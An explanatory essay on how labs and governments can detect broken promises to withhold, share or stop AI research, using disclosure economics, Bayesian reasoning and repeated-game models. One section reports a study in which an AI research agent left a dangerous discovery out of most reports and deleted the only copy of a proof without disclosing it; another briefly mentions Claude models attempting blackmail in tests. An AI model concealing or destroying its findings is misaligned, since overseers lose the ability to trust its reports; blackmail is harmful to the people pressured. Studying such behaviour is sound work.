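# Publishing Is Visible, Withholding Is Not: Detecting Broken Promises About AI Research

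## What publishing, withholding and secret work each leave to be seen

AI researchers have traditionally published their findings in public repositories, often with code and data, so that other groups can check the work and build on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) credited early leaders of machine learning with deliberately creating this norm of openness. OpenAI departed from it in February 2019, when it announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version because people might use it to write misleading news or spam. That decision set off the debate over publishing potentially dangerous AI results, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Frontier labs, the companies that develop models at or near the highest current capability, now withhold some of their work for commercial as well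 as safety reasons.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories wrote that no single lab was in a position to slow down alone. In a joint slowdown, each party would keep its promise only as long as the others kept theirs, so it would have to find out what the others did. This is hard with research because anyone can see a publication, but outsiders can't tell an unpublished result from no result.

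### One result, three fates

In an invented case, researchers at Alder, a frontier lab, discover how to cut by 90% the computing power needed to train a model to break into computer systems. The discovery is dangerous because many more groups could build such a model. Birch, a rival lab, and a foreign government would both like to know about it.

If Alder publishes, Birch can read the method, the experimental results, the date and the researchers' names, and can repeat the experiments to learn whether the method works. The foreign government and a criminal group can do the same. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, points out that a lab can release a withheld finding later but cannot take back a released one. Birch still can't learn from the publication date when Alder made the discovery and began to use it, which may have been long before.

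Withholding means having a result and not publishing it, for whatever reason. If Alder withholds the method, Birch can still see Alder's products, its job advertisements and its staff's other papers, none of which need change when Alder makes the discovery. Birch sees no paper on the cheap training of hacking skills, but it would also see none if Alder had tried and failed, or had never tried. Meanwhile, Alder can train its own models with the method. If one of them is surprisingly good at breaking into systems, Birch may grow suspicious, though more chips or better data could also explain the improvement.

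Outsiders cannot see Alder's motive either. It may be restraint, which means deliberately not publishing, or not pursuing, research that one judges dangerous. It may also be money. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that can keep an innovation secret may gain a larger share of the market. According to *on closed door ai safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong that draws partly on conversations with lab employees, most unpublished safety research probably stays inside the labs because writing it up takes time or because the findings are incremental. That is an informed guess, and the post includes the caveat that outsiders cannot know how much such research exists. Crootof also described a "pretext problem", in which a company exaggerates a danger to justify a silence that serves its own interests.

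Secret work is research that outsiders do not know exists. Suppose Alder's government sets up the project in a building that appears on no list. Birch now has nobody to ask, whereas when Alder merely withheld the method, an inspector would at least have known which company to visit. Scher (2026) makes the same distinction in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Countries that know who might break an agreement can negotiate monitoring and inspections, but when they do not know, the main difficulty is discovering that a project exists.

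A secret project need not be large. Scher argued that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. The best numbers come from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which cataloged 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power used in the original experiments. About half would have been possible with eight or fewer H100s, a common type of AI chip. The inventors of the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight older chips. Scher called clusters of this size "effectively undetectable" and knew of no method that could reliably find them all.

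These figures make the secret project look somewhat easier to hide than it would be. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in papers on ideas that had worked, so the failed attempts are missing. The requirements are also growing, and if the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. As Scher noted, many ideas that succeed in small experiments disappoint in large ones. A team that wants to be sure of its method therefore has to test it on more chips, which others are more likely to notice. Alder's researchers could probably make the discovery unseen, but they would find it harder to hide the training of a large model with it.

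Researchers' absence can also reveal secret work. Scher put the number of researchers who matter to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that a government might notice if a group of them dropped out of public life. This sign is becoming less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, because running copies of a model doesn't remove anyone from public life.

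### Three promises

Defection means breaking whichever promise a lab has made, so it can mean opposite things. A lab might promise to withhold dangerous results, to share its results, or not to do certain research at all. People who call for "cooperation" or "responsible" conduct do not always specify which promise they want, and what a rival can check depends on the promise.

| Promise | Breach | Can outsiders see the breach? | Can outsiders see compliance? |
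|---|---|---|---|
| To hold back dangerous results | Publishing one | Yes, everyone can | No. It looks the same as having no result, and private use continues unseen |
| To share results | Silence about one | No. It looks the same as having no result | In part. They see what arrives and cannot tell whether it is everything |
| Not to do the research | Secret work | No, because the party hides it on purpose | No. A lab that has stopped and a lab that hides its work well look alike |

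The promise not to publish is the easiest to police and perhaps the least reassuring. If Alder and Birch have both promised not to publish methods for training hackers, Birch can catch Alder publishing one without using spies. But Alder can keep the promise and still use the method in every model it trains. Birch also cannot give Alder credit for holding back, because it does not know whether Alder had anything to publish. Wasil and colleagues recorded that Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on AI capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress. Readers could have spotted an exception to that policy, but they had no way to count the papers Anthropic never released.

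Even when a breach is visible, it may be unclear who is responsible. Somebody can leak a result anonymously, or a group that promised nothing can find it independently and publish it. In 2019 the programmer Connor Leahy reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding it. Crootof reported that Leahy planned to release the copy but decided against it to support norms of responsible release. If Leahy had released it, the model would have become public without any action by OpenAI.

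A lab that has promised to share information, rather than withhold it, breaks its promise by staying silent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists things that labs could usefully tell one another, including safety incidents, near misses, alignment methods (techniques for making models behave as intended) and ways of measuring safety. If Alder reports two near misses in a year, Birch can read both reports but cannot tell whether there was a third. Birch can learn more by producing some of the evidence itself. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models, so neither had to wait for the other to volunteer the results. However, the exercise covered only public models, and a lab's most worrying results may come from models it has not released. Wider arrangements can be even harder to judge from outside. The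 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement between frontier labs, but according to *on closed door ai safety research* the full text was not public, so outsiders cannot tell which silences would break it.

A promise not to do the research is the most demanding kind and leaves the least for outsiders to observe. Scher examined this kind of promise as part of a proposed international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, under which governments would ban research that advances the most capable models. Because outsiders can see neither the research nor its absence, such an agreement needs verification, meaning methods that give one party justified confidence that another is complying.

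Events in December 2026 show the difference between promising not to do research and promising not to publish it. According to a New York Times report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause their research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that they had restricted access to their findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause. Readers can see from the statement that the labs are withholding methods, but not whether the research has slowed. A lack of new papers would not settle that question either.

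### Delays and partial announcements

Labs rarely publish everything or nothing. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and a lab can be open about one and not the others. It can also choose who gets access to its work and when. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019: a small version in February, a larger one in May, and the two largest at first only to partners who were working on defenses against misuse.

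Delaying a paper withholds its result until publication. *On Closed Door AI Safety Research* cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. During those six months, a rival sees the same thing as if there were no paper. After publication, the rival learns the result but may not learn of the delay unless the paper gives the date of the work. A rival checking whether a promise to share was kept can therefore mistake a late disclosure for a prompt one.

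When a lab announces a result without its method, outsiders learn that the result exists but not how it was obtained. The cryptography findings are an example. In their joint statement, the two companies announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, did not share them. The companies gave neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the labs had known. The US government knew more because the labs had promptly reported the weaknesses to it, which shows that a result can be disclosed to one government and withheld from its rivals.

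Even cybersecurity experts also struggled to judge how serious the announced threat was, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026), and investors sold cryptocurrencies and bought shares in security companies. Mixed messages from the government and the industry caused part of the confusion. In the same week, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the newer standards and published papers on the mathematics involved. Independent cryptographers were able to conclude that this attack was impractical, but nobody outside could check the withheld weaknesses in the same way.

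### Rivals in different countries

A government can demand records from a lab in its own country, question the lab's staff and punish it for lying, but nobody holds that power between countries. Because world politics has no common government, cooperation has to work through self-help rather than central enforcement, according to *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986). Each state must do its own detecting and retaliating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argued that restraint is rational for the two leading AI powers only if each has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Axios reported that labs and policymakers in the American debate already worry that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

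Inspectors need access to be confident that a state is complying, and states have good reasons to refuse it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Daley (2026) applied this argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*. A chip cluster that an inspector wants to examine may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once, and records showing that a training run stayed within a limit could also show how a lab organizes its most valuable work.

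Daley recalled the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, in which the two sides bargained over inspections because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. An experiment on eight chips produces no signal comparable to the tremor from an underground test.

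In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Each government would be promising to share information about these incidents, and would have to decide how to interpret the other's silence.

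Withholding leaves no direct trace, so a government or lab trying to detect it has to rely on indicators, which are observable facts that are more likely if the other party has broken its promise than if it has not. For example, a group of researchers may stop publishing, a model may improve faster than its known inputs explain, or an employee may leak information. Reciprocity can work only if these indicators are reliable enough, and appear early enough, to act on.

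## What an observer can infer from silence

Silence is the easiest indicator to collect, because Birch only has to notice that Alder has published nothing. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much such silence reveals, mostly by asking what investors should think of a company that keeps quiet about its prospects. The silence can be very revealing if investors know that the company has something to disclose, but otherwise they learn little from it. Outsiders usually don't know whether an AI lab has anything to disclose, so they usually learn little from its silence.

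### When everyone knows there is something to show

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) worked out what happens when a party certainly holds information and can prove it at no cost. Suppose everyone knows that Alder has run a safety test on its new model. The score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, and customers value the model at the score they expect it to have.

If Alder kept quiet whatever the score, customers would expect the average, 60. But then Alder would do better to reveal an 80 or a 100. Customers can work this out, so they take silence to mean 20, 40 or 60, and expect 40. Now Alder gains by revealing a 60 as well. That leaves 20 and 40, which average 30, so Alder also reveals a 40. If Alder is still silent, it must have scored 20. Economists call this process unraveling.

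The argument works only if Alder cannot fake its score. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that these models assume whatever a firm discloses is true, for example because an auditor has certified it. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) adds that the informed party may leave out part of the truth. The party gains nothing by doing so, because the audience assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

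Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) showed that unraveling can stop early if disclosure is costly. If proving its score costs Alder the equivalent of 25 points, revealing a 40 leaves it with 15, which is less than the 20 it would get if customers assumed the worst. Alder therefore keeps quiet, and customers can no longer tell a 40 from a 20. If proof costs only 5 points, Alder keeps 35 after revealing a 40, which is more than the 30 that silence would earn, so unraveling runs to the end. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) states the general condition that unraveling fails only if some firms would be worse off disclosing than letting everyone believe the worst of them.

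This model fits safety scores fairly well, because a lab loses little by showing one, but it is a poor fit for Alder's discovery about training hackers. To prove that the method works, Alder would have to let somebody see it or try it, which would give it away. The better the method, the more Alder loses by showing it and the more harm others can do with it. In the test-score example, unraveling begins when the lab with the best score discloses it. But the lab with the most impressive dangerous result has the strongest reason to stay quiet, so unraveling may never begin. A lab can publish a dated proof that it possesses a document without revealing the contents, but this doesn't show that the method in it works.

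The model also assumes that everyone agrees on the worst case. Alder's investors worry that it has discovered nothing. Alder has also agreed with a foreign government to stop such research, and that government worries that Alder has discovered something and hidden it. If both assume the worst when Alder is silent, they draw opposite conclusions.

### When there may be nothing to show

Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that the audience knows the party is informed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alder never ran the safety test, and that it could not prove it hadn't. Customers who hear nothing must consider three possibilities: Alder has no score (initially a 50% chance), it scored 20 (10%), or it scored 40 (10%). If it has no score, they expect the average of 60. Weighting the three possibilities gives an expected score of about 51, so Alder reveals a score of 60 or more and conceals a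 20 or a 40. If Alder scored 20, customers treat it like a lab that scored 51, because they cannot tell whether it ran the test.

The same result holds in later models with other kinds of evidence. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the common theme is that unraveling fails when the audience does not know how much evidence the party has and the party cannot prove that it lacks more. One of the paper's examples is a trader who hides bad early returns by pretending to have a shorter record. A lab could do the same by publishing its three latest safety tests and leaving out two earlier failures. The record would look complete to outsiders who don't know when testing began.

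A lab can also avoid producing results it would want to hide. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) examines parties that secretly choose what to learn. If Alder suspects that a test would go badly, it can skip the test and truthfully say that it has no result. A promise to share results does not cover tests that were never run, so Birch would also have to ask which tests Alder runs.

A lab can also hide the age of a result. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models parties whose information is accurate but of unknown age, and loses value as it gets older. A party with fresh information pays to certify its date, and one with stale information keeps quiet. The difference in value between one age and the next shrinks as the information gets older, so any certification cost, however small, prevents full disclosure. Similarly, a lab that tested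 its model last week has a reason to prove the date, but a lab whose test is 11 months old gains almost nothing by proving that it isn't 12 months old.

Sometimes later events expose a party that withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, considered investors who learn bad news about a company from another source. If the managers then release information showing that things are better than feared, investors can conclude that the managers had it all along. Similarly, Birch might publish a method that halves the cost of training, so that Alder appears to have fallen behind. If Alder publishes a method that saves 40% the next day, everyone can see that it had been withholding it. This inference becomes less safe as AI systems make it faster to invent or reproduce a method.

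### Putting numbers on silence

Birch learns little from Alder's silence. We can see this with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose that 10% of labs like Alder have a certain kind of dangerous result, and that a lab with such a result withholds it 80% of the time. Of 1,000 labs like Alder, 100 have the result, and 80 of those withhold it. The other 900 have nothing to publish, so 980 labs are silent. Of those, 80, or 8.2%, have the result, so Alder's silence lowers Birch's estimate only from 10% to 8.2%.

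The estimate fell because a lab that has the result is slightly less likely to stay silent (80%) than one that doesn't (100%). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 80% divided by 100%, or 0.8. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

What Birch can learn from silence therefore depends on how open Alder usually is. Each row of this table starts from the same 10% estimate.

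| How often a lab with such a result withholds it | Chance that a silent lab has one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.9% |

Silence is good evidence that an open lab has found nothing, but it is almost no evidence when the lab is secretive. The estimated chance that the lab is hiding a result doesn't rise above 10% in either case, because a lab with nothing to publish is always silent. Birch needs to see a change to become more suspicious, such as researchers who used to publish regularly and have stopped. Soviet physicists drew their conclusions about fission research from such a halt in publication.

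Birch may know more about the industry than about any one lab. If 20 labs are silent and each has an 8.2% chance of holding the result, independently of the others, there is an 82% chance that at least one has it. The true figure is probably lower, since labs working on similar problems tend to succeed or fail together. Still, a government could be fairly sure that some lab was withholding a dangerous result without having good reason to accuse any particular one.

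By the same arithmetic, labs that show restraint are at a disadvantage. Suppose that half of the 80 labs withholding the result do so because it is dangerous and the other half do so to make money. Then only 40 of the 980 silent labs, or about 4%, are holding back for safety, and Birch has no reason to treat any of them differently from the other 940. A restrained lab gives up the prestige of publishing and gets no concession from its rivals in return. It could announce that it is holding something back, but a lab with nothing to withhold could just as easily make the same announcement.

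A party with nothing to disclose has a similar problem, and solving it may cost as much as the party would gain. *Random Disclosure Costs* describes a case in which managers without information can set themselves apart by visibly spending money. Investors believe them only if they spend as much as the firm is worth on average, so nothing is left. Nobody withholds information in this case, but the managers who have none bear the expense of showing it.

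### Research that stayed inside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make advanced AI safe, is a rare case where we can compare a long silence with what lay behind it. In November 2018, MIRI announced in its *2018 update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the risks of publishing, and reported MIRI's concern that open publication could hasten an uncontrolled superintelligence.

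That concern was genuine, but MIRI had other reasons for the policy. It wanted to work quickly, and its staff thought that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time and help few people. Researchers also reported that they thought more freely in closed sessions, where they didn't have to consider whether each idea might speed up the development of dangerous AI and could decide later which ideas were safe to release. An outsider who assumed every unpublished result was dangerous would have misunderstood the policy.

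MIRI predicted that withholding its research would make it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, reduce the scientific feedback it received, and make it harder for donors to judge whether its work deserved support. Some donors gave anyway. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million in support that year, including $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. These funders evidently did not need to see most of the results published, but a rival government is unlikely to be as trusting.

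In 2018 MIRI's researchers were excited about their new directions, and none of them expected the work to end soon. By December 2019 they believed they were making steady progress but found the concrete results disappointing. A year later Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. During those two years an outsider could not have distinguished this project from one that was succeeding. Reading the published work would not have helped much, because MIRI warned that it was unrepresentative of the research as a whole.

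Outsiders still have only MIRI's word that the work failed, but that account is fairly credible because MIRI was admitting the failure to the donors who had paid for the work. As this case shows, an organization that withholds research partly for fear of dangerous discoveries can still be withholding disappointing results, though one example can't show how often this happens.

MIRI later became quiet for another reason. According to the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI decided in 2023 to put policy and public communication ahead of research. When Roko, an Effective Altruism Forum user, asked what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that the work of changing direction was a large part of why 2024 had looked quieter from outside. A rival counting papers would have seen fewer from MIRI and might have suspected a secret project.

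Frontier labs have not adopted a rule as plain as MIRI's, and their employees describe mixed practices. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. Two former OpenAI employees answered the LessWrong author's questions about unpublished safety research. One, a policy researcher, said that getting approval to publish had become harder, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. But the other, who had been on the technical staff, said that the company's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

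Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had grown wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival systems. Two Anthropic researchers described a more open policy. One said in 2023 that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

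These are a few people's recollections, some of them secondhand, so they cannot show how much research each lab withholds. They do make plausible the innocent explanations, such as minor findings and lack of time. A lab may also withhold a finding because it would help people defeat a model's safeguards, or because it is embarrassing. Insiders can sometimes separate the motives. Sandhaus and colleagues investigated in 2025 why makers of self-driving cars kept crash data to themselves, and found that the companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

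Labs might publish more of their bad news if people assumed the worst about labs that published none. But the public can also react badly to labs that disclose. After Anthropic reported that its Claude models had attempted blackmail in tests, one LessWrong commenter complained that news coverage had vilified the company for being the only one to publish such research. Another commenter thought some of the criticism was fair because Anthropic seemed to present related behavior as desirable, though others disputed that reading of the company's report. If the first commenter was right, the press punished the lab that disclosed and ignored the labs that stayed silent, which is the opposite of what unraveling requires.

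### Combining weak signs

Since silence alone can't raise Birch's estimate, Birch has to look for other signs and combine them, which is easiest with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the pieces of evidence are independent, Birch multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose that Birch puts the chance that Alder is running a secret project at 5%, and then notices that several senior researchers have stopped speaking at conferences, that Alder is advertising for more security staff, and that it has leased extra computing power. Birch estimates that each sign would have a 60% chance of appearing if there were a secret project. If there were none, the chances would be 30%, 40% and 20% respectively. The likelihood ratios are therefore 2, 1.5 and 3. Multiplying them gives 9, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into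 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. That is about six times Birch's original estimate, although each sign is weak evidence on its own.

Suppose that all three signs have a single innocent cause, which is that Alder is about to launch a product. Its researchers are too busy to travel, it is protecting the launch from leaks, and it expects many new users. The signs then appear together, so after seeing one, Birch learns little from the others. Without a secret project, the chance of seeing all three can be as high as 20%, the chance of the rarest sign, rather than 2.4% (30% × 40% × 20%). If a secret project would also produce the three signs together, with a probability of 60%, the combined ratio is only 3. Only the strongest sign then affects the estimate, which is 14%.

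Most real cases probably lie between 14% and 32%. An analyst who treats related signs as independent will be overconfident, because a long list of them may amount to one fact reported several times. But signs that tend to occur together don't always weaken a case. If a secret project would reliably produce all three at once, while in ordinary times they appeared independently, the ratio would be 60% divided by 2.4%, or 25, and the estimate would rise to 57%. Before multiplying anything, Birch should ask what else might have caused the signs and how often that happens.

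Birch should also count the signs it looked for and did not find, because an intelligence agency that reports only suspicious findings will make almost any lab look guilty. If Alder had leased no extra computing power, the likelihood ratio for that sign would be 0.5, since its absence is half as probable with a secret project (40%) as without one (80%). Combined with the other two signs, this would bring the estimate to 7%.

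Even a careful calculation won't settle a dispute between parties that distrust each other to different degrees. With a combined likelihood ratio of 9, an observer who began at 1% ends at 8%, and one who began at 20% ends at 69%, though neither has made a mistake. The likelihood ratios are also guesses, because nobody has a record of confirmed secret AI projects that would show how often each sign appears. Since the ratios are multiplied together, small errors in several of them can produce a large error in the result.

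### When the lab itself does not know

So far Alder has at least known what it was withholding, but that may change as AI agents take over more research. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) tested what agents do with a dangerous discovery. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent, that it had made and verified a discovery, and that no human could make the same discovery in a lifetime. The agent had to report its progress to an organization and could send no other messages. They also told it that these reports often leaked to the military.

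Each scenario contained one main finding and two or three others from mathematics, biology or physics. In each field the researchers tried eight different main findings, five of which people could use for harm as well as good. They never told the model that a finding was dangerous. In one case they told the model only that it had proved a fast way to factor large numbers, and it had to realize for itself that this would break much of today's encryption.

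OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes, it deleted the finding and did not report it. In one mathematics episode, the agent deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. The other three models, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted a finding, and whenever they did, they said so in the report.

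The percentages don't measure how often agents conceal results in ordinary research, because the discoveries were fictional and the warning about leaks gave the models a reason to keep quiet. But they do show how much the choice of model matters to the organization that relies on the report. Suppose the organization initially sees a 10% chance that its agent has found something dangerous, and the agent would omit such a finding 93% of the time. A report that mentions nothing dangerous lowers that estimate only to 9.4%, so the organization learns almost as little from its own agent as a rival would learn from the lab's silence.

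A lab could also break a promise unknowingly if its agent conceals a finding. If Alder had promised to share dangerous results with Birch, its director could mistakenly but sincerely say there were none, and the staff would sincerely tell an inspector the same thing. Alder could guard against this by keeping its own record of the agent's work where the agent cannot alter it, but someone would still have to read the record and recognize the discovery.

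## Why reciprocity depends on detecting violations

No court would enforce a promise between Alder and Birch, a foreign rival, so each side needs a reason to keep it. Reciprocity, which means keeping a promise as long as others keep theirs, can provide one. If Birch will stop cooperating once it learns that Alder has cheated, Alder has something to lose by cheating. How much Alder expects to lose depends on how likely Birch is to find out, and on how likely Birch would be to end the arrangement by mistake even if Alder kept its promise.

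### Cooperation when both sides see everything

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have promised each other not to do a certain kind of dangerous research. Each year in which both comply is worth 1 to each lab. A lab that secretly defects gains an extra g that year. If the arrangement breaks down, the labs go back to racing and both get 0 in every later year. Each lab values a payoff a year away at d times the same payoff today, where d is the discount factor. With d = 0.9, if both comply forever, the arrangement is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 to each lab.

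If Birch always discovers a defection within the year and then ends the arrangement for good, Alder complies as long as g is no more than the 9 it would lose from next year onward. Economists call Birch's rule a grim trigger. It works without trust between the labs, but only if neither knows when the arrangement will end. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) explains that cooperation unravels if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can punish a defection in that round, so both defect. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

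### When the evidence is noisy

Birch sees only indicators of Alder's research, and these sometimes appear when Alder has done nothing wrong. Economists studied the same problem in the 1980s because cartel members face it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if a firm cheats but also if customers happen to buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they compete normally for a fixed time and then go back to restricting output.

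In this model no firm ever cheats. Each can work out that the others have no reason to, so everyone knows that a low price came from weak demand. They still have to start the price war, because cheating would become profitable if they let low prices pass. Green and Porter argued that such price wars could hold a cartel together, though many economists had taken them as a sign that it was failing. They thought that the American rail freight industry of the 1880s was a real example. With numbers close to Porter's estimates for the railroads, a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each week gives about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks. An AI agreement could likewise collapse even though everyone had kept it, so the collapse would not prove that anyone had cheated.

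*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) gives a general method for analyzing such arrangements. In this method, a party considering cheating adds what it would get now to the value of the relationship that would follow each possible signal. The paper also shows that some solutions have a "bang-bang" property, meaning that the parties respond to each signal by going to an extreme, such as full cooperation or the worst punishment available. An all-or-nothing rule is therefore less crude than it looks, and it makes the arithmetic easy.

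### How much detection a promise needs

Suppose both labs watch for one public signal and permanently end the arrangement when it appears. The detection rate, q, is the probability that a defection produces the signal in a given year. The false alarm rate, f, is the probability that the signal appears when neither lab has defected.

If both labs comply, each gets 1 this year, and the arrangement survives into the next with probability 1 − f. Its value, V, is therefore 1 + d(1 − f)V, which gives

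V = 1/(1 − d(1 − f)).

If Alder cheats for a year, it gets 1 + g, and the arrangement survives with probability 1 − q. Cheating is then worth 1 + g + d(1 − q)V. Alder does at least as well by complying if

g ≤ d(q − f)V.

We only need to check whether a lab gains from defecting once. A lab that cheats without being caught faces the same choice again, so if it doesn't gain from cheating once, it doesn't gain from cheating repeatedly. The table shows the largest temptation the labs can resist when d = 0.9.

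| Detection rate (q) | False alarm rate (f) | Value of the arrangement (V) | Largest resistible g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 9 |
| 30% | 0% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 20% | 3.6 | 2.25 |
| 30% | 20% | 3.6 | 0.32 |

If Birch detects 10% of defections, the arrangement fails if cheating is worth more than about 11 months of compliance. With a 30% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate, it fails if cheating is worth more than about four months of compliance. The false alarms also reduce the arrangement's value to labs that never cheat from 10 to about 3.6, because the arrangement lasts only five years on average.

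Birch would deter Alder more by catching 30% of defections with no false alarms than by catching 90% with a false alarm every five years. False alarms give Alder less reason to comply, because it risks punishment even when it complies and because it loses less by defecting if a false alarm is likely to end the arrangement soon anyway.

The same condition gives the detection rate Birch needs, which is f + g/(dV). If cheating is worth three years of compliance and there are no false alarms, Birch has to catch a third of defections. A false alarm rate of 5% raises that to 53%.

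### The three promises

A promise to hold back dangerous results passes this test most easily. Everyone can see a publication, so q is close to 100%. False alarms come from leaks and from outsiders who find the same result independently. If these make Alder look guilty in one year out of 20, the labs can still resist a temptation of 5.9, which is probably more than the prestige of a paper is worth. But the condition covers only labs that have joined. A single group that sees no reason to wait can end the arrangement for everybody, as one did in 1939 when physicists tried to keep fission research unpublished.

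Silence is a very poor signal that a promise to share results has been broken, though it is the obvious one. If Alder finds something worth sharing in one year out of ten, and Birch treats every silent year as a breach, the false alarm rate is 90% and the arrangement is worth 1.1 instead of 10. If Birch ignores silence, it has no other way to detect a breach, so Alder can withhold whatever it likes.

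A fixed schedule for sharing discoveries would make violations easier to detect. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a technological leader that shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return gives up its own research toward a decisive advance in AI. In one version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader must hand over one unit of knowledge at fixed intervals, and the deal ends if it misses a date. The laggard can then see a missed date, but it can't tell whether the leader is cheating or has had bad luck and has nothing left to share, so the deal can collapse even if the leader is honest. In the paper's computations, the deal was still worth making under some conditions, mainly when discoveries came at a moderate rate and any one of them was unlikely to be the decisive one.

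A promise not to do the research combines the largest temptation with the lowest detection rate. For a small project that leaves almost no trace, the detection rate q might be a few percent, and at 3% the largest resistible temptation g is 0.27 even without false alarms. If detection can't be improved, the alternative is to reduce the temptation. In another version of their model, Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research that the leader could not monitor, and some deals still survived, for instance when the decisive advance was many years off or when accidents were likely or severe. The laggard was receiving useful technology anyway, so it preferred to avoid the expense and risk of a secret program. This result depends on the laggard being unable to make extensive use of its secret discoveries without the leader noticing, but a lab that uses a secret training method inside its own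 models might well escape notice.

Agreements among many labs need more information. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) relates the number of parties, N, to the information available each period, K. If (1 − d)N becomes very large compared with K, the parties can do little better than if they ignored the future. If (1 − d)N log(N) becomes very small compared with K, they can cooperate through random audits, in which every party is equally likely to be inspected each period. By the condition above, perfectly reliable audits of a randomly chosen third of the labs each year would deter any temptation up to 3. For twenty labs, that would be about seven audits a year. Getting labs and governments to admit the auditors would be difficult, because openness to inspection conflicts with security.

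### When each side sees different evidence

So far both labs have watched the same signal. In practice, Birch might rely on an informant and Alder on its analysis of Birch's models, and neither would show the other its evidence. Economists call this private monitoring. Kandori's (2002) survey, *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributed the subject's difficulty to the players' lack of common information. Theorists had only recently begun to make progress on it, but they had found some classes of games in which cooperation was possible.

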